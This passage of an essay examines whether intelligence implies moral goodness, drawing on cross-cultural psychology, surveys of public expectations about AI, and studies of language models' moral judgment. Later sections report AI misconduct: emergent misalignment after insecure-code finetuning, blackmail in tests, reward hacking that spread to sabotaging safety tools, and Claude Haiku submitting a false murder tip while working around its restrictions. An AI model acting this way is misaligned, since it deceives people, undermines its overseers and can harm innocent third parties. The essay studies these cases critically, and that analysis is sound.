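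The interviews alone cannot establish this definition, because adults anywhere would consider reliability if asked whom to send on an errand. Serpell's better evidence is that Chewa speakers and writers contrast the narrower words for cleverness and responsibility but use *nzelu* for both qualities together. The contrast also means that they can tell the two qualities apart.

Responsibility is not the same as moral understanding either. According to *is non conformity weird*, folk ideas of intelligence in many cultures emphasise obedience as well as social responsibility. An obedient child might throw stones at a dog because an adult told her to. The system in the story is extremely obedient, since it would plan how to torment a dog as readily as it would plan a software project. A Chewa farmer might still not trust it with an errand, but for some reason other than disobedience.

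### Four Luo words

*The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) reports that Luo speakers in a village in rural Kenya express intelligence mainly through four words. Roughly, *rieko* is knowledge or skill, *luoro* is respect, *paro* is initiative, and *winjo* is understanding what a situation requires. Peers, teachers and other adults in the community rated children on these qualities. The researchers compared the ratings with the children's scores on Western ability tests and their achievement in English and mathematics.

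The four concepts seemed to reflect two qualities, which the researchers called cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Only *rieko* and cognitive competence were related to test scores and school results. So the Western tests seem to measure some of what the villagers call intelligence, but they miss other qualities that the villagers value.

Whether respect is part of *intelligence* for the Luo depends on which Luo words are translated as "intelligence". A Luo psychologist visiting England might notice that the English admire people who are clever, sensible and considerate, and conclude that the English idea of intelligence has a moral side. Most English people would reply that being considerate is not part of being intelligent. To rule out a similar mistake in Kenya, researchers would need to show that Luo speakers themselves think the four words name parts of one thing.

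A broad idea of intelligence also need not include morality. *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001) describes a test of Kenyan village children's knowledge of how to cope with parasitic infections, which villagers value because most of the children have them. Scores on the test were either unrelated or negatively related to academic results, even after the researchers allowed for family circumstances. The researchers suggest that one kind of learning may take time away from the other. Schools overlook this important practical ability, but a selfish child can have it too.

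### The intelligent person in Taiwan

Yang and Sternberg (1997), in *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, first asked people in Taiwan to describe an intelligent person. Some of the attributes they named, as reported by Chung (2009) in *Taiwanese-Chinese Immigrants' Conceptions of Intelligence*, were being kind and compassionate, using intelligence to benefit others as well as oneself, and knowing when to assert oneself and when to draw back. Chung connects the kindness with the Confucian ideal of benevolence and the drawing back with Taoist modesty.

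Two new groups then rated every attribute on the list. One group rated how often an intelligent person shows it, and the other rated how important it was to their idea of an intelligent person. Yang and Sternberg grouped attributes whose ratings rose and fell together into factors. For example, if raters who scored kindness high usually scored politeness high too, both would belong to the same factor.

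The frequency ratings produced five factors: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence (dealing with others), intrapersonal intelligence (knowing oneself), and two about when to display one's intellect and when to hide it. In the importance ratings, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligence formed a single factor, alongside general cognitive ability, intellectual enjoyment and intellectual self-assertion.

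Frequency ratings are weak evidence of what a word means, since people may think that intelligent people often wear glasses. Importance ratings are better evidence. But Chung describes the list as a portrait of an *ideal* intelligent person, and people tend to imagine the ideal version of almost anyone as kind. A rough dentist is still a dentist, for example, even though the ideal dentist is gentle. General cognitive ability was also a separate factor in both sets of ratings, so the raters did not treat it as the same thing as kindness.

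In Taiwan, the term for artificial intelligence is *rengong zhihui*, and a smartphone is a *zhihui* phone. *Zhihui* can also mean wisdom, but people don't expect a phone to know when to draw back, so these names are weak evidence that people consider the machines wise.

Sternberg (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, concludes that people around the world share a core idea of intelligence that includes both cognitive and social-emotional competence. But some findings suggest that Westerners give more weight to cleverness and other people give more to character. Chung describes a study of parents in the United States in which immigrants from Cambodia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam thought that motivation and social skills mattered more than cognitive ability in an intelligent six-year-old, while Anglo-American parents thought the reverse. People within one society can also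 disagree. Baganda villagers in Uganda described *obugezi*, their word for intelligence, as slow rather than fast, while Baganda schoolteachers in town described it as fast.

### The wise man and the fool

A well-known story about culture and intelligence comes from the Kpelle people of Liberia. *How Would a Fool Do It?* (Shields, 2008) quotes Malcolm Gladwell's version from *The New Yorker*. The psychologist Michael Cole and his colleagues gave some Kpelle a basket of food, tools, containers and clothing and asked them to sort the contents. The researchers wanted them to put foods with foods and tools with tools, but the Kpelle put a potato with a knife, because you use a knife to cut a potato, and said a wise man would do it that way. When the researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the Kpelle sorted the items into the categories the researchers had wanted.

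The story has been retold in a magazine and a blog and may have been embellished, but published experiments support part of it. Scribner (1974), in *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, asked several groups to sort items and later remember them. People who had been to school or had more contact with modern life preferred categories like the researchers' own. But everyone used their own groupings to remember the items, so the people without schooling were also organising what they learned.

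In *Culture and Thought*, Cole and Scribner (1974) compared Kpelle children with and without schooling as they learned which cards an experimenter would call correct. In one problem, the red cards were correct. A child who works out that colour matters can solve the next colour problem faster than one who memorises the four red cards and has to start again each time. Unschooled children learned more slowly, and Cole and Scribner suggest that the younger ones may have been memorising cards. If so, part of what the others had learned at school was how to approach this kind of puzzle.

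If the story is accurate, anyone who saw only the Kpelle pairing the potato with the knife would have wrongly concluded that they could not sort things by type. They considered it sensible to sort by use. This was not a moral idea, since the pairing could be useful to a poisoner as well as a cook.

### Cave on a word for ranking people

Even where "intelligent" does not mean "kind", it is a compliment. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) calls intelligence a thick concept, one that evaluates as well as describes, and argues that people have used it to justify ruling over others.

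Cave begins with Aristotle, who argued that some people are born to rule because they possess reason, and that a man who lacks it is a slave by nature. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety than intellect, and kings claimed their thrones by inheritance or from God. The argument from intellect returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. In the nineteenth century, scientists measured skulls to try to prove that white people were cleverer. When that failed, Francis Galton argued that mental ability was inherited, and invented the word "eugenics" for the project of breeding better people.

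Alfred Binet designed his 1905 test for the more modest purpose of finding children who needed special education. The American psychologist Lewis Terman turned it into a way of ranking everybody and expected it to reveal enormous differences between races. During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American soldiers. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the results in a 1923 book that placed "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Cave says the book contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

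Cave says that some people's misuse of the concept of intelligence does not discredit the whole science of measuring mental ability, and he takes no position on that science. He is right, because a test can measure something real and still be used for a bad purpose, just as a tape measure would still be accurate if a government gave the vote only to tall people.

Even if "intelligent" evaluates as well as describes, it does not follow that intelligence is partly a moral quality. "Cruel" is a moral criticism, but "graceful" also describes and evaluates, and a thief can be graceful. The evaluation in Cave's history is mostly of rank, and Terman and Brigham did not ask whether the people they ranked highest were kind. The history does give us reason to be suspicious when someone moves from "this system is more intelligent" to "this system should decide", whatever the first claim was based on.

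### Tom and OmegaAI

If people treat intelligence as a sign of general worth, they may also expect an intelligent machine to be good. Myers and Everett tested this in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), using four pilot studies and five main ones. They registered their plans for all nine in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants in the main studies lived in the UK. The paper reports 3,895 participants in total, but the figures in its table add up to 3,913, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.

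In Study 1a, 695 people each read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. According to the description, experts had found this agent either extremely high or very low in one quality, either intelligence or morality. Intelligence meant the ability to reason, learn, understand the world and solve problems. Participants then rated the agent from 1 to 7 on several traits.

Participants rated the more intelligent agents as more moral (F(1,320) = 39.95). The description of intelligence accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in moral ratings, after excluding variation due to the other differences built into the study (partial η² = 0.11). Participants also rated the more moral agents as more intelligent, and thought Tom particularly unintelligent when he was immoral.

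Study 1b, with 739 people, instead described an agent whose intelligence rose from very low to superhuman. The agent was either Tom, who took a pill, or OmegaAI, which a machine learning breakthrough improved. Participants rated the agent before and after the change. The reported figures imply that Tom's moral rating rose by only about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

Perhaps these people had a broad idea of intelligence that included some goodness. In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think only of instrumental intelligence. They also divided morality into competence and motivation. Moral competence meant knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

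Participants expected a better planner to have more moral motivation as well as more moral competence. The expectation about competence is reasonable, since moral competence and planning both require predicting outcomes. In Study 2a, the description of intelligence accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in competence ratings and 16 per cent in motivation ratings, by the same measure as before. In Study 2b, the breakthrough again raised expected motivation more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

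Study 3 asked 365 people directly how the change in intelligence would affect the agent's other qualities. These are the average expected increases, each divided by the spread of people's answers:

| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

By convention, psychologists call an effect above 0.8 large. People expected about the same moral improvement in Tom as in OmegaAI, so it is unclear whether they make this inference more readily about machines. They also thought OmegaAI would become more trustworthy and more dangerous. These judgments can go together, because a new surgeon's skill is a reason to trust her and also means she could do more damage. However, the results on danger varied. Greater intelligence made OmegaAI seem slightly less dangerous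 in Study 2b and made no difference in Studies 1a and 2a.

One possible explanation is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's opinion of the others. Myers and Everett think it cannot be the whole explanation, partly because making an agent more moral affected its intelligence ratings more than making it more intelligent affected its morality ratings. This was true of Tom, but for OmegaAI the figures from Study 1b imply similar increases, roughly 1.0 and 1.1, which is about what a simple halo effect would produce.

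Every agent in the main studies was also at one extreme of intelligence or the other. Participants may have thought that a system with very low intelligence could hardly be moral, without thinking that great intelligence makes anyone more moral than average. They knew almost nothing else about the agent and had to give an answer. Myers and Everett acknowledge that they measured what people said about imaginary agents, and that people outside Britain might answer differently. They also mention earlier research in which participants associated superhuman ability in technologically enhanced people with immorality, the opposite of their own finding about Tom and his pill.

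### Expecting goodness and requiring it

Myers and Everett's participants expected an intelligent agent to be good, much as people expect a professional basketball player to be tall. People still call a short player a basketball player, whereas they stop calling a man a bachelor when they learn that he is married. Nothing in the results suggests that participants would have stopped calling OmegaAI intelligent if they had learned that it was wicked.

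Myers and Everett themselves say this expectation is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. They add that the expectation may be roughly right about today's AI systems, since developers put great effort into making them behave well. The danger is that people who attribute this good behaviour to intelligence may see less need for that effort.

To find out whether a language's word for intelligence requires goodness, researchers could ask speakers about sentences that describe someone as intelligent but bad. "She is highly intelligent and completely heartless" makes sense in English, while "he is a bachelor and his wife is a dentist" does not. Researchers could ask Chewa speakers whether someone can have *nzelu* and be impossible to trust. Responsibility would be part of the word's meaning if they said this makes no sense, but only something they hope for if they said it was a pity. Myers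 and Everett suggest studies that vary intelligence and morality together, and asking English speakers about a brilliant but wicked OmegaAI would be a similar test.

### How to tell a verbal dispute from a real one

The philosopher William James once found his friends arguing about whether a man had gone round a squirrel. The squirrel was clinging to a tree trunk, and as the man walked round the tree trying to see it, it kept moving so that the trunk was always between them. James answered that the man had gone round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been, so they had nothing left to argue about once James had distinguished the two meanings.

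David Chalmers, a more recent philosopher, recommends a test based on the same idea. The people who disagree stop using the disputed word and say what they mean in other words. If they still find something to disagree about, at least part of the dispute was real, and otherwise it was verbal.

Suppose a Chewa farmer denies that the theorem-proving system has *nzelu*, and Legg and Hutter insist that it is intelligent. If they had to avoid those two words, the farmer would say that nobody could rely on the system to look after people, and Legg and Hutter would say that it achieves difficult goals in many environments. Each side can accept the other's claim, so the dispute is only about words. Much of the contrast between societies is probably also about words.

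Some of the philosophers' disagreements would remain without the word "intelligent". Häggström would still disagree with Müller and Cannon about whether a very able machine that reflected on its final goal would keep it. Aristotle and Hume would still disagree about whether the good nurse sees a truth that the greedy manager misses.

Haugeland's claim that computers understand nothing is harder to test, because "understand" may also mean different things to different people. If a defender of chatbots and a follower of Haugeland agree about everything a chatbot does and how it works inside, but disagree about whether it "understands" the story, they should run the test again on that word. They may find that one of them means following the plot and the other means caring what happens to the hero. They may also reach a point where neither can find a simpler word, and then the test cannot help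 them.

People can also disagree about what "intelligence" should mean. The philosopher of education Robin Barrow, in *Developing Intelligence*, says that a definition in accepted use cannot be true or false, but that people can still ask whether it is coherent and useful. He defines intelligence as the capacity to reason and act with understanding in serious and complex matters. He thinks this requires a grasp of several traditions of inquiry, including science and ethics, so that a person can tell an ethical question from a scientific one and deal with each appropriately.

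Barrow also accepts that a criminal can be intelligent. On his view, then, intelligence requires some moral understanding but not virtue, which is close to moral competence without moral motivation. A swindler who understands why fraud is wrong could qualify, but the system in the story would not if it does not understand why cruelty is wrong, even though it could plan better than any swindler. Barrow admits that his standard belongs to a culture that has these traditions, and that people without science would not judge intelligence by scientific understanding.

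A definition like his may be useful to a school deciding what to teach, while a psychologist comparing crows would do better with a narrower one. It is a mistake to apply a test for the narrow meaning and draw a conclusion about the broad one. In Katete in the 1980s, most children failed to qualify for secondary school, and most of those who failed blamed their own lack of *nzelu*, although the examination had not tested whether anyone could trust them with an errand. The people who expected a cleverer OmegaAI to care more about others may have made the opposite mistake, crediting it with both halves of *nzelu* on evidence of only one.

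## Moral understanding and ability in today's language models

OmegaAI was imaginary, but researchers have run many experiments on the moral judgment of real language models. Moral understanding can mean predicting moral verdicts, giving reasons for them, applying those reasons to new cases, or caring about those affected. Most experiments test only one of these, and a model that does well on one may do badly on another.

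### Predicting verdicts

In the Moral Machine experiment, people on the internet decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. In 2025, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, put similar choices to 52 language models, usually at least 10,000 times each. From the answers they calculated nine preferences, such as how strongly a model favoured humans over pets. A score of 0 means that the feature made no difference, and 1 means that it decided every case. They then measured each model's distance from the human results:

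d = √ Σ (m_i − h_i)²

Here m_i is the model's score on preference i, and h_i is the human score. People scored about 0.6 for saving humans over pets and 0.2 for saving fit people over unfit ones. If a model scored 0.9 and −0.1, it would differ from people by 0.3 on each, and its distance on those two preferences alone would be √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42.

Among open-source models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tended to be closer to people (ρ = −0.54, where −1 would mean that every larger model was closer than every smaller one). OpenAI's GPT-4 was closest, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8. The median open-source model was at 1.2. Based on the human figures in the paper, a model that ignored the stories and tossed a coin would also be at roughly 1.2.

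The correlation is with size, and newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o's answers were further from people's than GPT-4's were, and one update to a small Llama model doubled its distance, from 0.8 to 1.6. The method is also a problem. The 52-model study labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2", and Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the labels were "(A)" and "(B)" instead. If a small model tends to choose Case 1 whatever it describes, it will seem to have hardly any preferences. Larger models may do better partly because their answers depend more on what the question says.

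A model whose moral choices match people's is not necessarily right. The human participants preferred to save fit people and people of high status. Some Claude models preferred the reverse, which put them further from the human results, but it is hard to see why this is a moral failing. Kilov and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller.

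### Giving reasons

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared explanations instead of verdicts. They asked philosophy undergraduates why acts such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral were or were not wrong. For each of ten acts, they paired one of the best student answers with GPT-4's first answer, and 286 American adults compared the two without knowing that a machine had written one of them.

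Participants modestly preferred GPT-4's answers. On a scale from −10 (always choosing the student) to 10 (always choosing GPT-4), the median was 1.4 for overall quality, 3 for intelligence and 1 for virtue. They saw no difference in compassion. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of participants identified it more than half the time. GPT-4 may have failed this version of Turing's game partly because it wrote better than the students, which fits Turing's worry that a machine might lose by being unlike a man. Its answers were also slightly longer, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the ratings to style.

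Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American to treat such findings with caution because the column's questions are so difficult.

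Another reason for caution is that developers train chatbots to write replies that people rate highly, so asking people to rate a chatbot's advice tests something very close to what it was trained to do. The result is still impressive, since Appiah also writes for readers and has decades of practice. But it shows only that readers found the reasons good, and they can be wrong about hard cases.

Zhu and Lazar avoid this problem by scoring models against the philosophers' checklists. The three leading models scored only 68 to 72 per cent when they wrote free-form analyses of 100 dilemmas, but they covered far more of the philosophers' points when they wrote their own checklists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the earlier tests had failed to elicit the models' knowledge.

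That seems right, but a small and much older model, Mistral 7B, captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In free-form answers, Mistral scored 54 per cent and Gemini 72. So listing relevant considerations is apparently easy for a language model, but organising them into an argument is harder. In addition, an automated judge decided whether each point appeared, and a long list has more chances to include it.

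Hills also requires the reasons to lead to the conclusion, but a model might reach its verdict in some other way and then write a suitable explanation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed the existing tests. According to *Position* (2026), they found that even tests that mark a model's explanation do not check whether it supports the decision. A test could check this by changing a fact the explanation relies on. If a model says a lie is wrong because it will hurt someone, it should reconsider when the lie hurts nobody.

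### Applying reasons to new cases

A good reason should also hold when the question is reworded. Suppose a chatbot answers no when asked whether a hospital should continue treating a dying man, and no again when asked whether it should stop. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found this kind of inconsistency in a 2025 paper. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models and 285 Americans. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. Unlike people, the models also tended to answer "no", although GPT-4o was an exception, according to the preprint.

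The researchers then compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version that had only been pretrained showed neither bias, but the version tuned as a chatbot showed both. Maier attributes the biases to the tuning. If he is right, these errors don't show that the model had failed to learn moral concepts from human writing. It may have learned to answer "no" during tuning because that cautious answer earned good ratings.

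Those models date from 2024. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2. They gave each model pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. If a model judges X worse than Y, and Y worse than Z, it should judge X worse than Z. Otherwise no ranking of wrongness can explain its choices.

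Each of the five models went through six groups of stories twice, with the order of the stories in each pair reversed the second time. In 36 of the resulting 60 sets of choices, the way the model leaned on every pair fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Coin tosses for the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

But in 26 of the 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking or the places where it broke down. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, giving the same result in both orders for three of the six groups. In one group, Grok's ranking almost reversed. If the researchers listed the principles in a fixed order, a model that tended to choose whichever story came first could produce a tidy ranking, and then its reverse when the order was switched, without weighing anything. Wasson and colleagues accept that a consistent ranking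 does not prove moral competence.

They also acknowledge that order affects people's moral choices. They ran every model without letting it reason first, taking its answer from the probabilities of the first word. People would probably be less consistent too if they had to answer before thinking. The results show that these models' immediate answers are inconsistent, which matters if someone uses them without letting them reason first, but a model that reasons at length might do better.

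Applying a reason is also harder when nobody has pointed out where it applies. Kilov and colleagues found that models did better than ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several did significantly worse than people when irrelevant details surrounded the morally relevant facts.

### A proposal for better tests

In the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere propose ways to test moral competence and not only moral performance. Freire and colleagues summarise the three difficulties the paper describes.

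The first is the facsimile problem: a good answer may be copied from the training data. The roadmap therefore calls for cases unlikely to appear there. In one that UAB mentions, an infertile man's father donates sperm for artificial insemination, so the man raises a child who is biologically his half-brother. A model that matched this case to texts about incest might condemn it, although no relatives had sex.

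The second difficulty is that many considerations can matter at once, while others do not matter. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning her surprise party. Whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A tester could take one story and change such details one at a time. A competent model should change its answer when the party is added, but not when the day changes. Testers should also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple choice and when it was open-ended.

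This would test application much better than asking for a verdict on one famous dilemma. It would also help test reasons, since it would show which facts change a model's answer. But if a developer trained a model on thousands of such variations, the testers would need new ones.

The third difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and professions, so a test cannot use the same answer key for everyone. The roadmap suggests that researchers around the world may need to develop tests for their own cultures.

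May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He also says that nobody yet has the tests to establish it. Without such tests, his doubt is reasonable, but he and his colleagues have not measured whether today's models are morally competent.

### Whose morality the models have learned

In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70). This is good evidence about how one early chatbot answered a questionnaire, but developers have since changed their data and training a great deal.

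More recent results suggest that models from different countries make similar moral judgements. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, the Chinese model DeepSeek and three American models all ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. *The Morality of Probability* (O'Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models consistently favoured outcomes that expressed care and virtue. The developers' nationality may therefore matter less than the training text their models share, much of which is in English.

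The shared ranking is not entirely Western. The four models also ranked violations of sanctity second or third, and Jonathan Haidt, whose theory supplied the principles, associates a strong concern for sanctity with conservatives and with societies outside the West. The average rankings are also misleading, because they can suggest that a model has a settled morality when it has none. For three of the models, including DeepSeek, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets of stories.

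Developers also add their own views. *Governing AI through character* examines Anthropic's public documents and argues that the company's judgments enter its model, Claude, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, but the company decides which other kinds of disagreement count as misalignment, a departure from the values its developers intended. A Chewa farmer who asked Claude for advice would get a mixture of what people have written and what a company in San Francisco thinks is good.

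### Whether ability brings good values

The Moral Machine results are weak evidence that greater ability brings good values with it. Larger models tended to agree more with people, but the correlation was moderate, and newer models sometimes agreed less. Even a perfect correlation would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only that a system could be highly intelligent without having good values.

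*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect greater ability to improve moral reasoning. It divides moral reasoning into breadth, meaning how many beings and relationships an agent considers, and depth, meaning how far it follows the consequences. Both take computing power, so an agent with little of it has to neglect one or the other. A more able agent can consider the dog, its owner and the neighbours, and also what happens next week. But Kanwal and colleagues measure improvement against a moral objective that the agent already has. Extra computing power would likewise make the paperclip machine better at producing paperclips.

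*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, tests the connection more directly. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed morality. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of these, about a fifth of its answers were plainly malicious, while the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. For example, the retrained model wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to someone who said they were bored.

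The researchers repeated the training with the same insecure code, but this time the user explained that it was for a computer security class. After this training, the model still behaved decently. So bad code alone did not have this effect, and it mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving someone.

This supports the orthogonality thesis for systems of roughly GPT-4o's ability. Training on a few thousand examples gave the model very different values, and it could still write fluent English and working programs. The experiment doesn't show that the same would be true of a superintelligence, or of a mind that reflects on its goals, the kind Müller and Cannon have in mind. It is also unclear whether the model had a final goal, since most of its answers were still harmless.

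The result also gives some support to the thesis's critics, because the model's values changed together. Learning to deceive programmers made it cruel to bored people and hostile to humanity, which would be surprising if each value were a separate setting. Heylighen and Railton both expect a mind's values to be connected to the rest of its thinking. However, this connection can be used just as well to make a model bad as to make it good, so it doesn't show that intelligence tends to make a mind good.

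The connection probably comes from human writing, in which characters who deceive people in one way often harm them in others. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company similarly attributes Claude's use of blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says newer models no longer behave this way.

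IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic found a related effect in a model trained on real coding tasks that the company had used in developing Claude. The model learned to cheat on the tasks, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools. The researchers could prevent most of this other behaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it no longer generalised from cheating to sabotage.

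In both experiments, the model seems to have used a moral distinction correctly. In one it responded differently to teaching and deceit, and in the other to permitted and forbidden cheating, although the code or the cheating was much the same. Betley's model was then malicious in new ways, on subjects that its extra training had not covered. To do that reliably, it needed some grasp of what is malicious. It comes closest in these experiments to the clear-headed amoralist, since it could apply moral concepts to new cases and used them to choose the worse option.

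### A false tip in Philadelphia

Experiments like these mostly record what a model writes, but in October 2026 Anthropic reported on things its models had done on real websites. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* describes the most troubling case. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a police tip form. Claude filled it in, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and sent it.

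The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The company had instructed Claude never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

One explanation is that Claude misunderstood the situation. It was producing examples, and it may have treated the form as a place for sample text, like someone who types "John Smith" to see whether a form works. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* says that Claude left the name and contact fields blank, even though the tip asked the police to get in touch. This fits the explanation, since someone who seriously wanted to mislead detectives would be unlikely to leave those fields blank. But leaving them blank also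 complied with the rule about personal data, so Claude may have followed its instructions literally and missed their point.

That would be a failure of moral understanding in the third sense. If asked, Claude would almost certainly have said that sending the police a false tip about a murder is wrong, but it may not have applied this to a form it was filling in as an exercise. A sensible office temp with the same instructions would see that a false murder tip is destructive, even though nobody had listed it.

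Or Claude may have recognised all this but given it too little weight compared with finishing the task. "Concern" here can mean that harm to other people reliably changes what a system does, whether or not the system feels anything.

Anthropic could try to separate these explanations by rerunning the task on a harmless copy of the page, adding one sentence each time. If Claude stops when told that the form goes to real detectives, it had probably made a mistake about the facts. If it stops only when told that false tips waste detectives' time and hurt the victim's family, it had failed to see why the facts mattered. If it still sends the tip, it lacks concern. Each version would need several runs, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. A reminder might also work by making Claude more cautious about everything.

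Ignorance is a less convincing excuse in most of the other cases. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's diagnosis of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, it submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. A system that works around a restriction has usually registered it in some way. The most likely cause is training that rewards finished tasks, which would leave a model with too little regard for the restriction even if it could explain why restrictions matter.

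None of the cases shows malice, and news reports of the failures don't include how many thousands of pages Claude handled properly. But the cases show that a model can give excellent moral advice and still act in a way it would advise against. Anthropic warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage in more powerful models. If the company is right, greater ability will not remove the problem without further training.

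### The missing test for caring

No current test shows whether a model cares about anyone. In the experiments by Cheung and colleagues, models chose to give money away or help a competitor more often than people did. Such choices would be good evidence of generosity in a person who then had to pay, but the models had no money and no competitors. Readers of GPT-4's explanations could judge only whether the writing sounded compassionate.

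Freire and colleagues say that current models lack moral competence in the strong sense, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. They may well be right, but they infer this from their view of what such models are. No experiment has measured concern for others in these models and found it missing.

At least if concern means a steady tendency to protect others, researchers would get closer to an answer by observing models' behavior over months. A model that consistently protected people, even when this slowed its work, would have the tendency that the Philadelphia case calls into doubt. A sentimentalist would still want to know whether the model felt anything, which its behavior could not establish.

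## Whether a system without moral understanding can be a moral agent

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police could have led detectives to investigate an innocent man. If Claude is a moral agent, people can blame it for that, perhaps along with Anthropic. Otherwise, any blame belongs to the people who built and used Claude.

Some philosophers think a machine's acts could be right or wrong even if nobody could sensibly hold it responsible for them.

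### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can do good or evil without having a mind. They start with what makes anything an agent, and give three criteria:

1. Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings by changing its own state.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without any outside stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes, as a person does when learning from experience.

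An ordinary thermostat meets only the first. Whether a more complicated machine meets all three depends on how closely you look, which they call the "level of abstraction". One of their examples is a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of its roughly 300 boxes stands for a position, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. An operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If the machine loses, the operator throws away the beads it used, and if it wins, the operator puts them back with extra beads of the same colours. After enough games, the machine stops losing.

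Someone who watches a whole tournament sees a player that learns, while someone who has read the operator's instructions sees a fixed rule for moving beads about. Floridi and Sanders therefore count the machine as an agent at the first level of abstraction but not at the second. Language models are similar. A user who talks to one all afternoon may notice it picking up her preferences, while an engineer sees the same fixed numbers applied to a longer and longer text. The engineer's view doesn't count much against the model, since a neuroscientist who knew every law of the brain might say something similar about the user.

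Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, who each look after a hospital patient. Both monitor the patient, decide on treatment, and revise their methods when a treatment fails. H kills the patient and W cures her. One of them is human and the other is a program, but readers can't tell which from the description, so Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

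The example works rather like Turing's game, and an opponent will object that it leaves out what matters most, such as whether H meant to kill. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody can observe a mind directly, so intentions should not decide who counts as a moral agent. But courts can't observe minds directly either, and they still distinguish murder from accident by examining what people did and knew.

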